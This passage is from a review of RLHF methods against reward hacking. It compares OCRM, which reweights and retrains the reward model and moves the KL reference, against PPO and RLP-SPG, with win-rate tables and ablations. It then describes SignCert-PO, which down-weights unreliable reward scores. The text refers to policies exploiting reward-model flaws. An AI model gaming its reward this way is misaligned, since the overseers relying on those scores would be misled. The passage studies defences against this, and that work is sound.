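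This is a serious problem for long texts. If a policy makes each token in a 100-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000. A few pairs would then dominate training. Reweighting also can't supply responses that are missing from the data. The language-model experiments used 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 responses. A kind of response that the SFT model writes once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 56 times, but one it writes once in 10 million would probably not appear at all.

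To control the weights, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. The weight of 17,000 then becomes 1.01. If each token were 5% less likely instead, the pair's weight would go from about 0.00004 to 0.99. Retraining therefore weights such pairs almost equally, so the reward model probably couldn't have adapted much to the current policy. The researchers used the full weights in the two-dimensional example, where reweighting clearly restored the reward model's accuracy.

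### How much of the gain comes from reweighting

OCRM retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and continued PPO from the latest policy. It computed the KL penalty against the policy at the start of the current stage instead of the SFT model. It used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model both to supply the labels and to measure how often each policy beat the reference responses in the dataset.

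| Task and policy | Ordinary PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | – | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (with GRPO) | 64.9% | – | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

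OCRM beat ordinary PPO in every row. More training can't explain its gains on summaries, because PPO had 300,000 samples, as many as three-stage OCRM and more than the two-stage version. The gains on the chat task were much smaller. The Pythia 1B summary results come from three runs with different random seeds, and the other rows come from single runs.

The table also includes an outside test of RLP-SPG, which did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper's description, so differences in implementation may have contributed to the worse results. RLP-SPG's results on the Pythia 1B summaries varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points.

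To find out which parts of OCRM mattered, the researchers changed them separately on the Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL reference produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method. The retrained reward models account for at most the other 4.2 points. In the main experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM, so a 4.2-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that retraining the reward models helped.

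The researchers moved the KL reference because they expected a reweighted reward model to be more accurate near the current policy. This can't fully explain why the change helped, since it also helped with the original reward model. Moving the reference lets the policy travel further from the SFT model, much as a smaller β would. The researchers tried different values of β in ordinary PPO, and the best ones improved it but did not match OCRM.

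Results with other weight settings don't show whether the weighting itself causes the gain. In two-stage runs with a slightly different Pythia model, powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend, while PPO got 64.4%. The comparison doesn't include a run that retrained the reward model with all weights equal to 1, which would be more informative. If that run did as well as OCRM, the benefit would come from switching to a freshly trained reward model, which may not share the flaws that the policy had begun to exploit.

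Retraining more often made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because each switch resets PPO's value function, which then needs time to become accurate again. Asghari and colleagues found the opposite when they updated both models after every 64 labels, but their updates added new preference information and restarted neither model.

The gains did not depend on using a Skywork reward model as the judge. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, provided both the training labels and the final judgements, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two-stage OCRM 62.9% and three-stage OCRM 70.4%. Each OCRM stage continued training the policy from the previous stage, and the policies kept improving, whereas the continued policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment collapsed. This may be because OCRM's KL penalty was 500 times as strong (a β of 0.05 instead of 0.0001).

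### Leaving the reward model unchanged

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the same reward model throughout and make the policy learn less from scores that seem unreliable. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a variant of GRPO. For each response, it calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the score from above the prompt's average to below it, or from below to above:

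Δ = |A| / d

A is the response's score minus the average, and d is the distance between the network's representation of the response and the average representation for that prompt. The method multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where a larger ε makes the method more cautious. Suppose two responses both score 0.2 above average, with distances of 1 and 4. Dividing 0.2 by each distance gives Δ values of 0.2 and 0.05. If ε is 0.05, the policy learns from the first response at 75% of the usual strength and learns nothing from the second.

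SignCert-PO needs no new labels, no retraining and no access to the old preference pairs. It considers changes only to the final layer because the same calculation for all the weights quickly ran out of memory. Ono and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm instructions with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, using a gold reward model as the judge. In most settings its policies had the highest win rate of the methods compared, which included the GRPO variant alone, reward-model ensembles and behaviour-supported regularisation. The reward model was also more accurate during training. The researchers say SignCert-PO can be combined with methods that change how the reward model is trained.
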